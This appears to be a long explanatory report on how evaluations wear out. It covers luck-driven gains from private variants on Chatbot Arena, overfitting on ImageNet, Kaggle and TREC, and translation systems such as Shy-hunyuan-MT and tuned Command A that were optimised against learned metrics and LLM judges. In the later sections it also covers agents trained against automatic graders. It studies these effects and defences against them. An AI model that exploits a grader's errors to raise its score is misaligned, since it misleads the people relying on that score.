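Repeated use wears out a small leaderboard much faster than a large one. When developers test many versions of a system on the same few items and publish the best result, that result is partly luck. Researchers have found little of this effect on tests with tens of thousands of items, even after years of heavy use. That evidence is least reassuring for agent benchmarks, many of which have fewer than a hundred tasks.

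A suspiciously high score can have other causes. A model may have met the test's items in training, or systems may have improved until the test no longer separates them. New items of the same kind help distinguish these cases. If a developer picked the luckiest of many scores, the system's score falls back to its true level. A model that memorised the old items drops more than models that never saw them. Systems that have reached the test's ceiling keep their high scores on the new items, and only harder tasks will separate them.

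### The best of 27 identical models

Suppose a company submits 27 copies of one model under different names, and each copy's score has a standard error of 10 rating points. Any differences between their scores are due to chance. Each copy has a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring more than two standard errors (20 points) above its true level. The chance that none of the 27 does so is 0.9772^27, or 0.54, so there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one does.

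The average gain comes from weighing every possible value of the highest error by its probability. If φ(z) is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the share of the distribution below z, the highest of N independent errors averages

∫ z × N × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

standard errors. The factor N × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(N−1) is the probability density for one of the N errors being z while all the others are lower.

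| Identical copies | Average gain of the best, in standard errors | Gain if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 |

The company therefore gains about 20 points without any real improvement. Going from 27 copies to 100 adds only another 5 points. Collecting four times as many votes or test items halves the standard error, which halves the gain for any number of copies.

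In practice a company's variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. Suppose the variants' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10. The measured ratings will then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, and the best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is real, because choosing by score tends to pick a better variant. The other 14 points are luck and will disappear if people judge the winner again from scratch.

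### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators use a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into ratings, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Several of them work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

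*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that companies could test models under anonymous names and publish only the result they preferred. It counted 27 such variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Over the same period, it counted 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

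Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

Arena correctly replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores is statistical noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, and with that error two equally good models would differ by 12 points on average. But a company exploits this noise when it publishes the better of two scores. The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to explain by chance, so part of it may be a real difference in quality.

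The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main discussion. These figures are inconsistent, because more variants should give a larger gain. Arena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. This criticism is fair, because the spread determines the gain. Arena estimates that a company gains about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

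A rough calculation supports a figure of about that size. Between models of similar strength, one percentage point in the win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. The standard error of the win rate after n votes is 0.5/√n. For 1,000 votes, that is 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points. Testing 27 equally strong variants with 1,000 votes each and picking the highest scorer would therefore gain about 22 points. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the gain would be about 14.

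Messing (2026) resampled real Arena votes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and got similar results. With a median of 163 votes per model, the best of 27 variants gained 45 points. With 3,464 votes, which was typical for a newly listed model, the projected gain was 10 points.

Even 10 points can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model beat the twentieth only 58 per cent of the time. That corresponds to a lead of 56 points, or about 3 points per place, so a model that gained 10 points by luck would move up three or four places.

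Hays and colleagues prove that companies can benefit from submitting copies of a model even if every copy appears publicly, because each one is another chance to come first. They propose that each company rank its own models before the votes come in. If the votes contradict the company's order, those models all receive the lowest of their scores. A company that ranks a copy below the original therefore gains nothing if the copy scores well by luck. The method requires almost nothing extra from the organisers, and it makes the leaderboard more accurate if companies know which of their models are better.

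### Learning what voters like

New votes show when a model's high score was luck, but not when its developer tuned the model to voters' tastes. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard operators' statement that the version of Llama 4 Maverick they listed was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reports that Meta's standard version performed much worse on the same leaderboard.

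Developers can also learn from the prompts, because each time Arena shows a model to a user, the model's developer may see what the user asked. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3 per cent.

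Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also puts the share of open models at 40.9 per cent and accuses the critics of reporting only 8.8 per cent. They disagree mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues list fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 per cent, and adding the models with downloadable weights brings their total to 38.6 per cent.

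Old prompts are useful because users repeat each other. Cohere received prompts from Arena in December 2024, and 7.3 per cent of them came up again word for word in January. To measure the value of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

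| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objects that ArenaHard has no human votes, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. It is also unclear whether the gain should count as overfitting, since a model that has learned to answer the sort of question Arena users ask is better for those users. MMLU is multiple-choice, so it can't show whether the improvement extends to other people's open-ended requests. The safest conclusion is that developers with more Arena data can specialise in what Arena measures, and that a business with different needs should give the ranking less weight.

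### What Arena has changed

The operators have adopted some of the critics' proposals. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 they strengthened the filter that limits how often the most common prompts count. The filter removes about 10 per cent of votes. They also improved the weighting that corrects for some models appearing more often than others. In September 2025 they added a "preliminary" label for models that companies had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has collected enough new votes.

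But companies can still test several variants in private. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 2026, sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and commits Arena to sharing the results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version of the policy that also covers agents, has the same rules.

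How well the "preliminary" label works depends on whether the operators keep counting the old votes. Suppose a variant gained 22 points by luck from its first 1,000 votes and then receives 2,000 more after its release. If the operators combine all the votes, about 7 of the 22 points will remain. If they count only the votes cast after release, they lose the first 1,000 votes but remove the bias completely.

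### Large tests that lasted

Some heavily used tests have held up better than theory suggests. Since about 2010, researchers have used ImageNet, a collection of photographs, to compare models that recognise objects. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent.

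The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If years of tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since they had benefited from the most trial and error on the old images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest new images, they almost exactly reproduced the old scores. The old test therefore remained a good guide to which model was better, but not to how often a model would be right on new photographs.

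The size of the test helps explain this. Researchers usually reported results on 50,000 ImageNet images. With that many images, a model with 80 per cent accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and the top scorer among 1,000 equally good models would gain only 0.6 points by luck. On an agent benchmark with 100 tasks, the top scorer would gain 13 points.

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, provides broader evidence. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and their scores on a hidden part decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two scores in 120 contests. They found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the top entries. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, found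 that the two scores generally rise and fall together.

One exception was a contest with a public test set of only 90 items, and another drew its roughly 4,000 items from seven people. Agent benchmarks look more like these contests than like ImageNet. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, has 89 tasks. Its published error margins clearly separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing also counted the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from the software around each model, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

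Individual contestants can also overfit even when the field as a whole does not. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, one team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) explains that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

The evidence of overfitting on a search leaderboard is weaker. *MS MARCO* (2021) tested entries on 45 queries that were not among the 5,793 used for the public ranking. The public leader came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure. This could be mild overfitting, but with only 45 queries it could also be chance.

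A language model's training data may also include the test items. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on about 1,200 new problems written in the style of a popular public test. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, while the strongest models lost little or nothing. Models that were better at reproducing the old problems tended to have larger drops. On ImageNet, by contrast, all the models' accuracy fell by similar amounts. The pattern in the arithmetic results is better explained by memorisation than by the new problems being harder.

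### The Ladder

A contestant can exploit a leaderboard more effectively by combining many submissions than by choosing the best one. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a contestant submits 500 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 55 per cent. If the contestant instead takes the roughly half of the sets that scored above 50 per cent and answers each question as most of them did, the public score rises to about 65 per cent. This works because each of those sets is right slightly more often than wrong on the contest's questions. On new questions, the contestant would still score only about 50 per cent.

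Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that gives away less information. It works as follows.

1. The organisers choose a margin, for example one percentage point.
2. When a contestant submits an entry, a program scores it but does not show the score yet.
3. If the new score beats the contestant's best published score by more than the margin, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it.
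4. Otherwise the program shows the old best score again.

Suppose the margin is one point and a contestant's published best is 70 per cent. If the next entry scores 70.6, the contestant will still see 70. If the one after that scores 71.4, the contestant will see 71. The published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many entries the contestant submits. The random guesser can no longer tell which sets of guesses scored just above 50 per cent, and so has almost nothing to combine.

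Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's possible error grows very slowly with the number of entries. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 can multiply the error by 10 under Kaggle's method, but raises the Ladder's guaranteed limit on error by only about a quarter. In data from a real Kaggle contest with little overfitting, the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method.

The Ladder would miss more real improvements on a small benchmark. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 points, and a margin that large would hide most of them. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also found a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small. The method is therefore best suited to large tests with automatic scoring, where it is least necessary.

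### Ten years of gains over weak baselines

Having no leaderboard brings a different problem, because papers can report improvements over weak baselines without advancing the field. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected results on TREC's test collections from papers at two leading conferences, going back to 1998. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence that search had improved over the decade. Most papers had used a weak baseline, often one below the median of the original TREC participants. Only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system from the original campaign.

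Suppose the best system in the original campaign scored 0.30. One group raises its own baseline from 0.22 to 0.25, and the next year another group raises its own from 0.23 to 0.26. Both report a gain of 0.03, and both gains may be real, but neither system beats the original best. This can happen without any overfitting if each group chooses its own baseline and nobody checks the new results against the old ones.

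Armstrong and colleagues proposed regular comparisons over time and set up an online database of runs to make them easier. A public leaderboard serves the same purpose, because everyone can see the score to beat. Agent developers who report only that a new method improved their own agent can repeat the search researchers' mistake, so they should also report the best known result on the same tasks.

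### What an agent benchmark can afford

TREC avoids most of these problems by using new topics every year. Participants get no scores until they have submitted their runs, so they cannot use the assessors' verdicts to choose what to submit. Groups may enter several runs, but the number is public. Old topics remain available for development, where overfitting is less harmful. A collection can still wear out if researchers keep treating its scores as final results, and this may have happened to the 2019 Deep Learning collection.

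TREC-COVID, the 2020 campaign on pandemic literature, could not replace its topics so easily. It ran five rounds in under four months, starting with 30 topics and adding five each round. Participants could see the judgments from earlier rounds, so a system could have scored well by returning documents that assessors had already judged relevant. The organisers prevented this with residual scoring, which Voorhees describes. Before scoring a run, they removed every document already judged for that topic, whether relevant or not.

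Suppose assessors judged documents 1 and 3 relevant in the first round. In the second round, a system returns documents 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, in that order, and only document 5 is new and relevant. Ordinary scoring would give the system a precision of 2/3 for its top three documents. Residual scoring deletes 1 and 3, which leaves 4, 5 and 6, so the precision is 1/3.

The method prevents both deliberate and accidental copying, but it tends to lower scores because the relevant documents that are easiest to find have been removed. Systems can still be compared within a round. Scores are also less stable because they use only that round's judgments. The fifth round's scores used only about 23,000 of the about 69,000 judgments the campaign had by the end.

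Residual scoring would suit agent tasks that produce many separate findings. If agents look for errors in a company's accounts, organisers can publish the errors that judges confirmed in the first round and give credit only for new ones in the second. Residual scoring would not work for a travel plan, because judges cannot delete the parts of a plan that resemble an earlier one and still assess the rest.

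Other defences take almost no effort. Organisers can limit the number of entries, publish all the results and have each team name its main entry before judging starts. They can also withhold scores during the contest, which is better than showing unreliable ones, as BASALT's public leaderboard did. When judging is quick, it is also practical to judge the winner again with new judges and new tasks, which would have taken about 32 hours in BASALT.

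Hiding tasks protects a benchmark less than it seems to. *MLE-bench* (2024) has agents enter old Kaggle contests and scores them against the hidden rankings, because entries sometimes overfitted to the public ones. But people may have discussed solutions to those contests online. Even if organisers write new tasks and keep them secret, the developer can read them when the agent runs on the developer's servers. In that case, organisers should treat the tasks as public after the first use.

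New tasks are therefore the strongest protection, and they add relatively less work when people do the judging. At seven hours per task, the human work for 220 new GDPval tasks would take about 1,540 hours, plus time for writing and reviewing the tasks. Judging a single model already takes about 2,000 hours. With automatic scoring, each new model takes almost no human time, so new tasks make up most of the work. A human-judged benchmark with enough staff time to test several models a year probably also has enough to replace its tasks.

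## What changed when automatic metrics replaced human judgments of translation?

Automatic metrics let developers test a translation system in minutes at almost no cost, and much of the progress in machine translation since 2002 depended on them. But a metric's errors are systematic, so it can underrate one kind of system year after year, and developers who optimise for it learn to exploit its errors. WMT therefore still ranks systems by human judgments, although newer metrics match those judgments far better than the first ones did.

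### How BLEU works

In 2002 Papineni and colleagues at IBM published *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Human evaluations could take weeks or months, and nobody could reuse them for a new system. BLEU compares a system's output with reference translations written by people. These references can be reused for any number of systems, like the relevance judgments in a test collection.

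With the usual settings, the formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. The counts are clipped, so a word counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, an output of ten "the"s gets a p₁ of 2/10 instead of 10/10.

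BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is e^(1 − r/c) when c < r and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference is "The committee will meet again on Monday to discuss the new budget", and a system writes "The committee will meet on Monday to discuss the budget". All ten words of the output occur in the reference, so p₁ is 10/10. Seven of its nine two-word sequences match (all but "meet on" and "the budget"), as do five of its eight three-word sequences and three of its seven four-word sequences. The fourth root of 1 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7 is 0.68. The output has 10 words and the reference has 12, so BP is e^(−0.2), or 0.82, and BLEU is 0.55. In practice, programs add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating these fractions, and they differ in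 how they split text into words.

### What it made possible

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on Chinese news that three systems and two people had translated into English. Ten English speakers and ten bilingual people rated a sample of 250 sentences from 1 to 5. BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the bilingual group's. With only five translators, and the two humans far better than the machines, these correlations provide little evidence about whether BLEU can distinguish between two similar systems.

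Researchers still adopted it quickly. NIST used a variant in its translation evaluations from 2002. Developers could now change a system during the day, score it overnight and keep only the changes that helped.

Automatic metrics also let researchers tune a system directly. The statistical systems of that time combined several scores for each possible translation, such as how likely the words were and how fluent the sentence was, and researchers had to decide how much weight to give each score. In 2003 Franz Och published a method that searches for the weights that give the best result on an automatic measure such as BLEU. The search has to evaluate far too many settings for human judges to do it.

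BLEU also gave researchers a common scale, which helped them recognise some real breakthroughs. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, reported a BLEU score of 28.4 on a WMT test set as part of its main evidence. Marie and colleagues (2021) reviewed 769 machine translation papers from the preceding decade and found that almost 99 per cent reported BLEU, and about three quarters reported no other measure of quality.

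### Where BLEU went wrong

BLEU's basic weakness is that it can score a wrong translation above a correct one. In the example, adding "not" to the reference gives "The committee will not meet again on Monday to discuss the new budget", which means the opposite but scores 0.76. The shorter, correct translation scores 0.55. BLEU counts the extra "not" as one wrong word among 13.

BLEU also misses many errors in word order, as Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn explained in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). An output can be cut wherever a two-word sequence fails to match, and the pieces can be put in any order without lowering the score. The shorter translation splits into "the committee will meet", "on Monday to discuss the" and "budget", so "Budget on Monday to discuss the the committee will meet" also scores 0.55. An output with k words and b matching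 two-word sequences has k − b pieces, which gives (k − b)! possible orders. That is only six here, but 40,320 for an 18-word sentence in their paper, and people would find most of those versions worse than the original.

These losses affect rankings mainly when they are unequal across systems, and Callison-Burch and colleagues found such cases. In NIST's 2005 evaluation of translation from Arabic, the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. It was the output of a statistical system edited by English speakers, so it was fluent but often used different words from the references. With this entry included, BLEU explained 14 per cent of the variation in ratings of how much meaning the systems preserved, and 0.2 per cent of the variation in ratings of fluency. In a second comparison, BLEU severely underrated Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, against statistical systems.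 Och's method had tuned statistical systems to BLEU, but Systran was not tuned this way.

BLEU's correlation with human scores at WMT was usually high, which its defenders could cite as evidence for the metric. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that a few very bad systems were often responsible for the high correlation. Suppose that people give five systems 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 points, and a metric gives them 32, 31, 30, 31 and 32. The correlation is zero. If a sixth system gets 40 points from people and 10 from the metric, the correlation over all six rises to 0.99, but the metric is still useless for choosing among the five good ones.

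Mathur and colleagues removed such outliers from the 2019 WMT results, using a rule based on each system's distance from the median human score. For English–German, dropping two of 22 systems cut BLEU's correlation with human scores from 0.97 to 0.81. They also warned against looking only at the top four systems, because a correlation over so few similar systems varies widely by chance. They advised against relying on small gains in any metric without human evaluation to support them.

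Summarisation had much the same history with ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. Its simplest form reverses BLEU's precision by measuring the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. The shorter sentence about the committee contains 10 of the reference's 12 words, so it scores 0.83. ROUGE became the standard measure in NIST's summarisation campaigns and in research generally. Because the score depends on using the same words as the reference, a summary with a false statement can score well and a good summary written differently can score badly. When Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) showed people news summaries, they clearly preferred GPT-3's to those of trained systems with much higher ROUGE scores.

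### Metrics trained on past judgments

WMT had collected many years of human scores, and researchers began to use them as training data. COMET, which Rei and colleagues published in 2020, starts with a language model trained on text in about a hundred languages. The model turns the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A smaller network compares these lists and predicts the score a person would give. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the gap between predicted and actual human scores. COMET can therefore give a high score to the translation "The panel will convene once more" when the reference is "The committee will meet again", although they have only two words in common.

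MetricX, from Google, works on the same principle and was trained partly on errors marked by professional translators. Some learned metrics, such as CometKiwi, score a translation by comparing it with the source text instead of a reference translation, so developers can use them on any text.

WMT, the campaign that supplied the training data, also tested the resulting metrics. In 2022 its organisers checked how often each metric agreed with people about which of two systems was better. MetricX, the best metric, was right for 85.0 per cent of the pairs, COMET-22 for 83.9 per cent and BLEU for 70.8 per cent. Guessing would be right half the time, so BLEU's margin over chance was only about three fifths of MetricX's. The organisers used the subtitle of their report to tell readers to "Stop Using BLEU".

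### Choosing translations with a metric

A good metric can also help produce translations. In reranking, a system generates several candidates and submits the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does this with metrics that need a reference. It scores each candidate using the other candidates as references, then picks the one with the highest average. Suppose a metric gives candidates A and B a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.7. The averages are 0.7 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, so the system submits B. Developers can also use a metric as the reward in training.

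These methods often improve translations, but they raise the metric's score by more than they raise quality. Suppose ten candidates differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the metric's errors have the same spread. The winner will typically score about 11 points above the average candidate, but only half of that lead is real. The rest is luck, as with the best of many leaderboard variants. New votes remove that luck on a leaderboard. Here, only a different judge can reveal the problem, because on new test sentences the system picks its output with the same metric again and benefits from the same errors.

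A second metric may share too many of the first one's errors to be a useful check on it. If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second will show a gain of 8.7 points where the real gain is 5.4. Shared errors are likely because most learned metrics are trained on the same WMT judgments, and many are built on the same language models.

### WMT25: two rankings of the same translations

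Of the 36 teams in WMT25, eleven said they used MBR decoding, and nine separately mentioned a reference-free metric. The organisers released an automatic ranking, AutoRank, before the human one so that teams could write their papers. It combined three learned metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi) with two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that AutoRank might favour systems that rerank their output. They mixed five scores to limit this bias, but acknowledged that learned metrics tend to agree with each other and that some teams had probably optimised for LLM judges too.

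Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later judged. Kocmi and colleagues report that human judges ranked it "considerably lower" and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The judges placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first, or statistically tied for first, in only two pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean.

The table shows Kendall's tau between the automatic and human rankings of the machine systems, calculated from the published scores. The places in the last column also count the human translation as an entry.

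| Language pair | Tau | Shy's automatic place | Shy's place with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–Ukrainian | 0.67 | 1 | 2–3 |
| English–Czech | 0.60 | 1 | 2 |
| English–Japanese | 0.48 | 1 | 8–12 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | −0.20 | 1 | 11–16 |

These values are far below the level of about 0.9 at which search researchers treat two rankings as equivalent. Part of the gap comes from noise in the human scores. The judges also saw few very bad systems, and including more of them would have raised tau. But noise can't explain a negative value or why one system came first almost everywhere.

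Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy's training was the cause. Its developers used reinforcement learning with two automatic scores as the reward: a larger version of XCOMET, and an LLM judge prompted in the same way as AutoRank's two but built on a different model. Shy was therefore optimised for scores closely related to three of the five in the ranking. People still ranked it best among the small open systems for ten language pairs, although it has only 7 billion parameters.

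The effect is clearer with Laniqo, a system that used both MBR decoding and a reference-free metric. For English–Czech, it had the second-highest XCOMET score of all the systems, 0.608, compared with 0.522 for Claude 4. But human judges gave Laniqo 66.1 points and Claude 79.6. Claude was among the systems that gained most from human judging. It was twelfth in the automatic rankings for English–Chinese and English–Russian, but human judges placed it in the top five for both.

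The best natural experiment compares two versions of Cohere's model Command A. The organisers collected translations from the ordinary version, and Cohere entered a version that it had tuned for the contest and that also used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. In AutoRank, 1 is the best score.

| Language pair | AutoRank, ordinary | AutoRank, tuned | Human score, ordinary | Human score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
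| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved for all six pairs. Human scores rose for four of them, fell slightly for Czech–German and collapsed for Egyptian Arabic. A developer with only the automatic scores could not have told these cases apart.

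The Arabic result occurred because CometKiwi doesn't take the target language or dialect as input, so it can't penalise the systems that wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. All three learned metrics scored the tuned version of Command A higher than the ordinary one, as did the Command A judge, although its prompt named the target language. Only the GPT-4.1 judge scored the ordinary version higher, by 80.0 to 75.4. The scoring error with dialects would have occurred even if nobody had optimised for a metric, but optimisation gave developers a reason to move towards translations that benefit from it.

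The metrics also disagreed with each other. Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems' scores on each paragraph into ten bands, separately for each metric. For 24 per cent of the translated paragraphs, the highest and lowest bands across the metrics were at least six apart. The organisers looked for a simple cause, such as systems copying the source text, but found no consistent pattern.

### BLEU's partial comeback in 2026

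The WMT26 organisers decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking, but they did test metrics against the new human scores. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper by Tencent's translation team, reproduces the results for eight language pairs. The paper uses the comparison to promote the team's own LLM judge, but the other figures come from WMT's official report.

Soft pairwise accuracy measures how well a metric ranks systems. For each pair of systems, a statistical test turns the human scores into a confidence, from 0 to 1, that the first system is better, and a second test does the same with the metric's scores. The agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two confidences. For example, if the human scores give 0.95 and the metric's scores give 0.75, the agreement is 0.80. A metric whose confidence was always 0.5 would still score at least 0.5. The last column is a correlation that measures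 how well a metric captures differences between translations of the same passage.

| Metric | Type | Agreement on systems | Correlation on passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | Matching character sequences | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on word fragments | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | Learned, with reference | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Learned, with reference | 0.822 | 0.540 |
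| CometKiwi-22 | Learned, no reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Four years after WMT told researchers to stop using BLEU, a version of it ranked systems better than the learned metrics that had replaced it. This may be because developers had spent those years optimising for COMET and similar metrics and had mostly ignored BLEU, so BLEU's errors were no longer concentrated in the leading systems. WMT had also started producing reference translations by correcting machine translations or selecting references automatically, which may help metrics that count matching words, as BLEU does. Learned metrics may also be less reliable on the long passages WMT now uses, since researchers have mostly tested them on single sentences.

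Even so, returning to BLEU would be a mistake. COMET-22 was still slightly better on single passages, and BLEU would probably lose its advantage once developers started tuning for it again. The result suggests that a metric that agrees with people one year may not keep doing so.

Learned metrics do especially badly when all the candidates are good. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics with human scores to find a way to pick the best of several translations. The comparison used eight systems' translations of about 200 WMT25 passages for each language pair, English–Chinese and English–Russian. The best metric reached a tau of 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian. The best LLM judges, which compared two translations at a time, reached 0.23 and 0.31.

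Those figures are low partly because the human scores are noisy. The Chinese annotators agreed so little with each other that no metric could have agreed with them closely. The metrics in this test also worked without reference translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that metrics with references beat large language models on single passages that year, although the language models were strong at ranking whole systems.

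The Amsterdam team used the LLM judge to choose what it submitted. If other teams do the same, the LLM judges that now agree best with people will be the next metrics that systems exploit.

FACET, one of the metrics entered in WMT26, ranked human-corrected machine translations 1.3 on average and translations that people had written from scratch 13.3. Correcting machine output may produce better translations than writing from scratch, or the metric may favour text that began as machine output. FACET's scores can't show which explanation is right, and *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) leaves the question to the official human evaluation.

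### Why WMT still pays people

Human evaluation is expensive. Kocmi and colleagues report times that imply annotators in 2025 spent about 2,100 hours on the 14 language pairs judged with error span annotation, or about 150 hours per pair. No developer could pay for that much work after every change to a system. Metrics gave researchers fast feedback, let them tune systems automatically, and provided some measure of quality for the many languages and systems that nobody could afford to have people judge.

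Human judges make mistakes as well. For English–Serbian, some annotators marked every word of a translation as an error because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. A researcher who re-annotated 40 of the documents concluded that the official ranking had probably underrated two systems for this reason. But those systems had not been trained to exploit the annotators, and someone was able to find the mistake by reading the translations.

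The organisers had tried a compromise in which metrics chose the entries that people would judge, usually about 18 of some 40 per language pair. This creates a problem like pooling bias, because people never judge a good system that the metrics underrate. For Egyptian Arabic, IRB-MT ranked 22nd on the automatic metrics. People judged it because WMT reserved eight places for small open systems, and they ranked it seventh. Llama 4 Maverick, one place lower in the automatic ranking, had no reserved place, and its official result is still the automatic one. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the organisers would stop using metrics to choose which entries people judge. WMT kept only the option of removing obviously broken systems or, if there were far too many entries, the worst of the large or closed ones.

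Learned metrics need human scores to train on, and WMT can detect that a metric has stopped working only by comparing it with new human judgments of current systems. The 2022 comparison could not have shown that COMET-22 would fall behind BLEU by 2026.

Developers of AI agents face a similar problem when they train an agent against an automatic grader and then report its score from a similar grader. They can use the grader freely during development, as translation researchers did with BLEU, but they need to base the final result on judgments that played no part in training or in choosing the output. The WMT25 rankings suggest that a second automatic grader is a poor substitute for human judges.

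## Can a language model stand in for the assessor?

A language model can replace an assessor in ranking search systems that differ clearly in quality, as long as those systems don't use a similar model to choose their own results. Under those conditions, an LLM judge's ranking agrees with an assessor's about as well as two assessors' rankings agree with each other. The judge's and assessor's rankings agree much less on the order of the best systems, and developers can exploit the judge by building it into the systems they submit. There is less evidence about LLM judges on agents' work than on search results, and that evidence is less favourable.

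### Relevance by lottery

Researchers tried to do without assessors long before language models could read documents. Soboroff recalls a 2001 experiment prompted by Voorhees's finding that different assessors' judgments produce similar rankings of systems. Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan wanted to know how much the judgments could vary before the ranking became unreliable. They picked documents at random from the pool, labelled them relevant and scored the systems. The resulting ranking was roughly right, except that the best systems scored like the worst.

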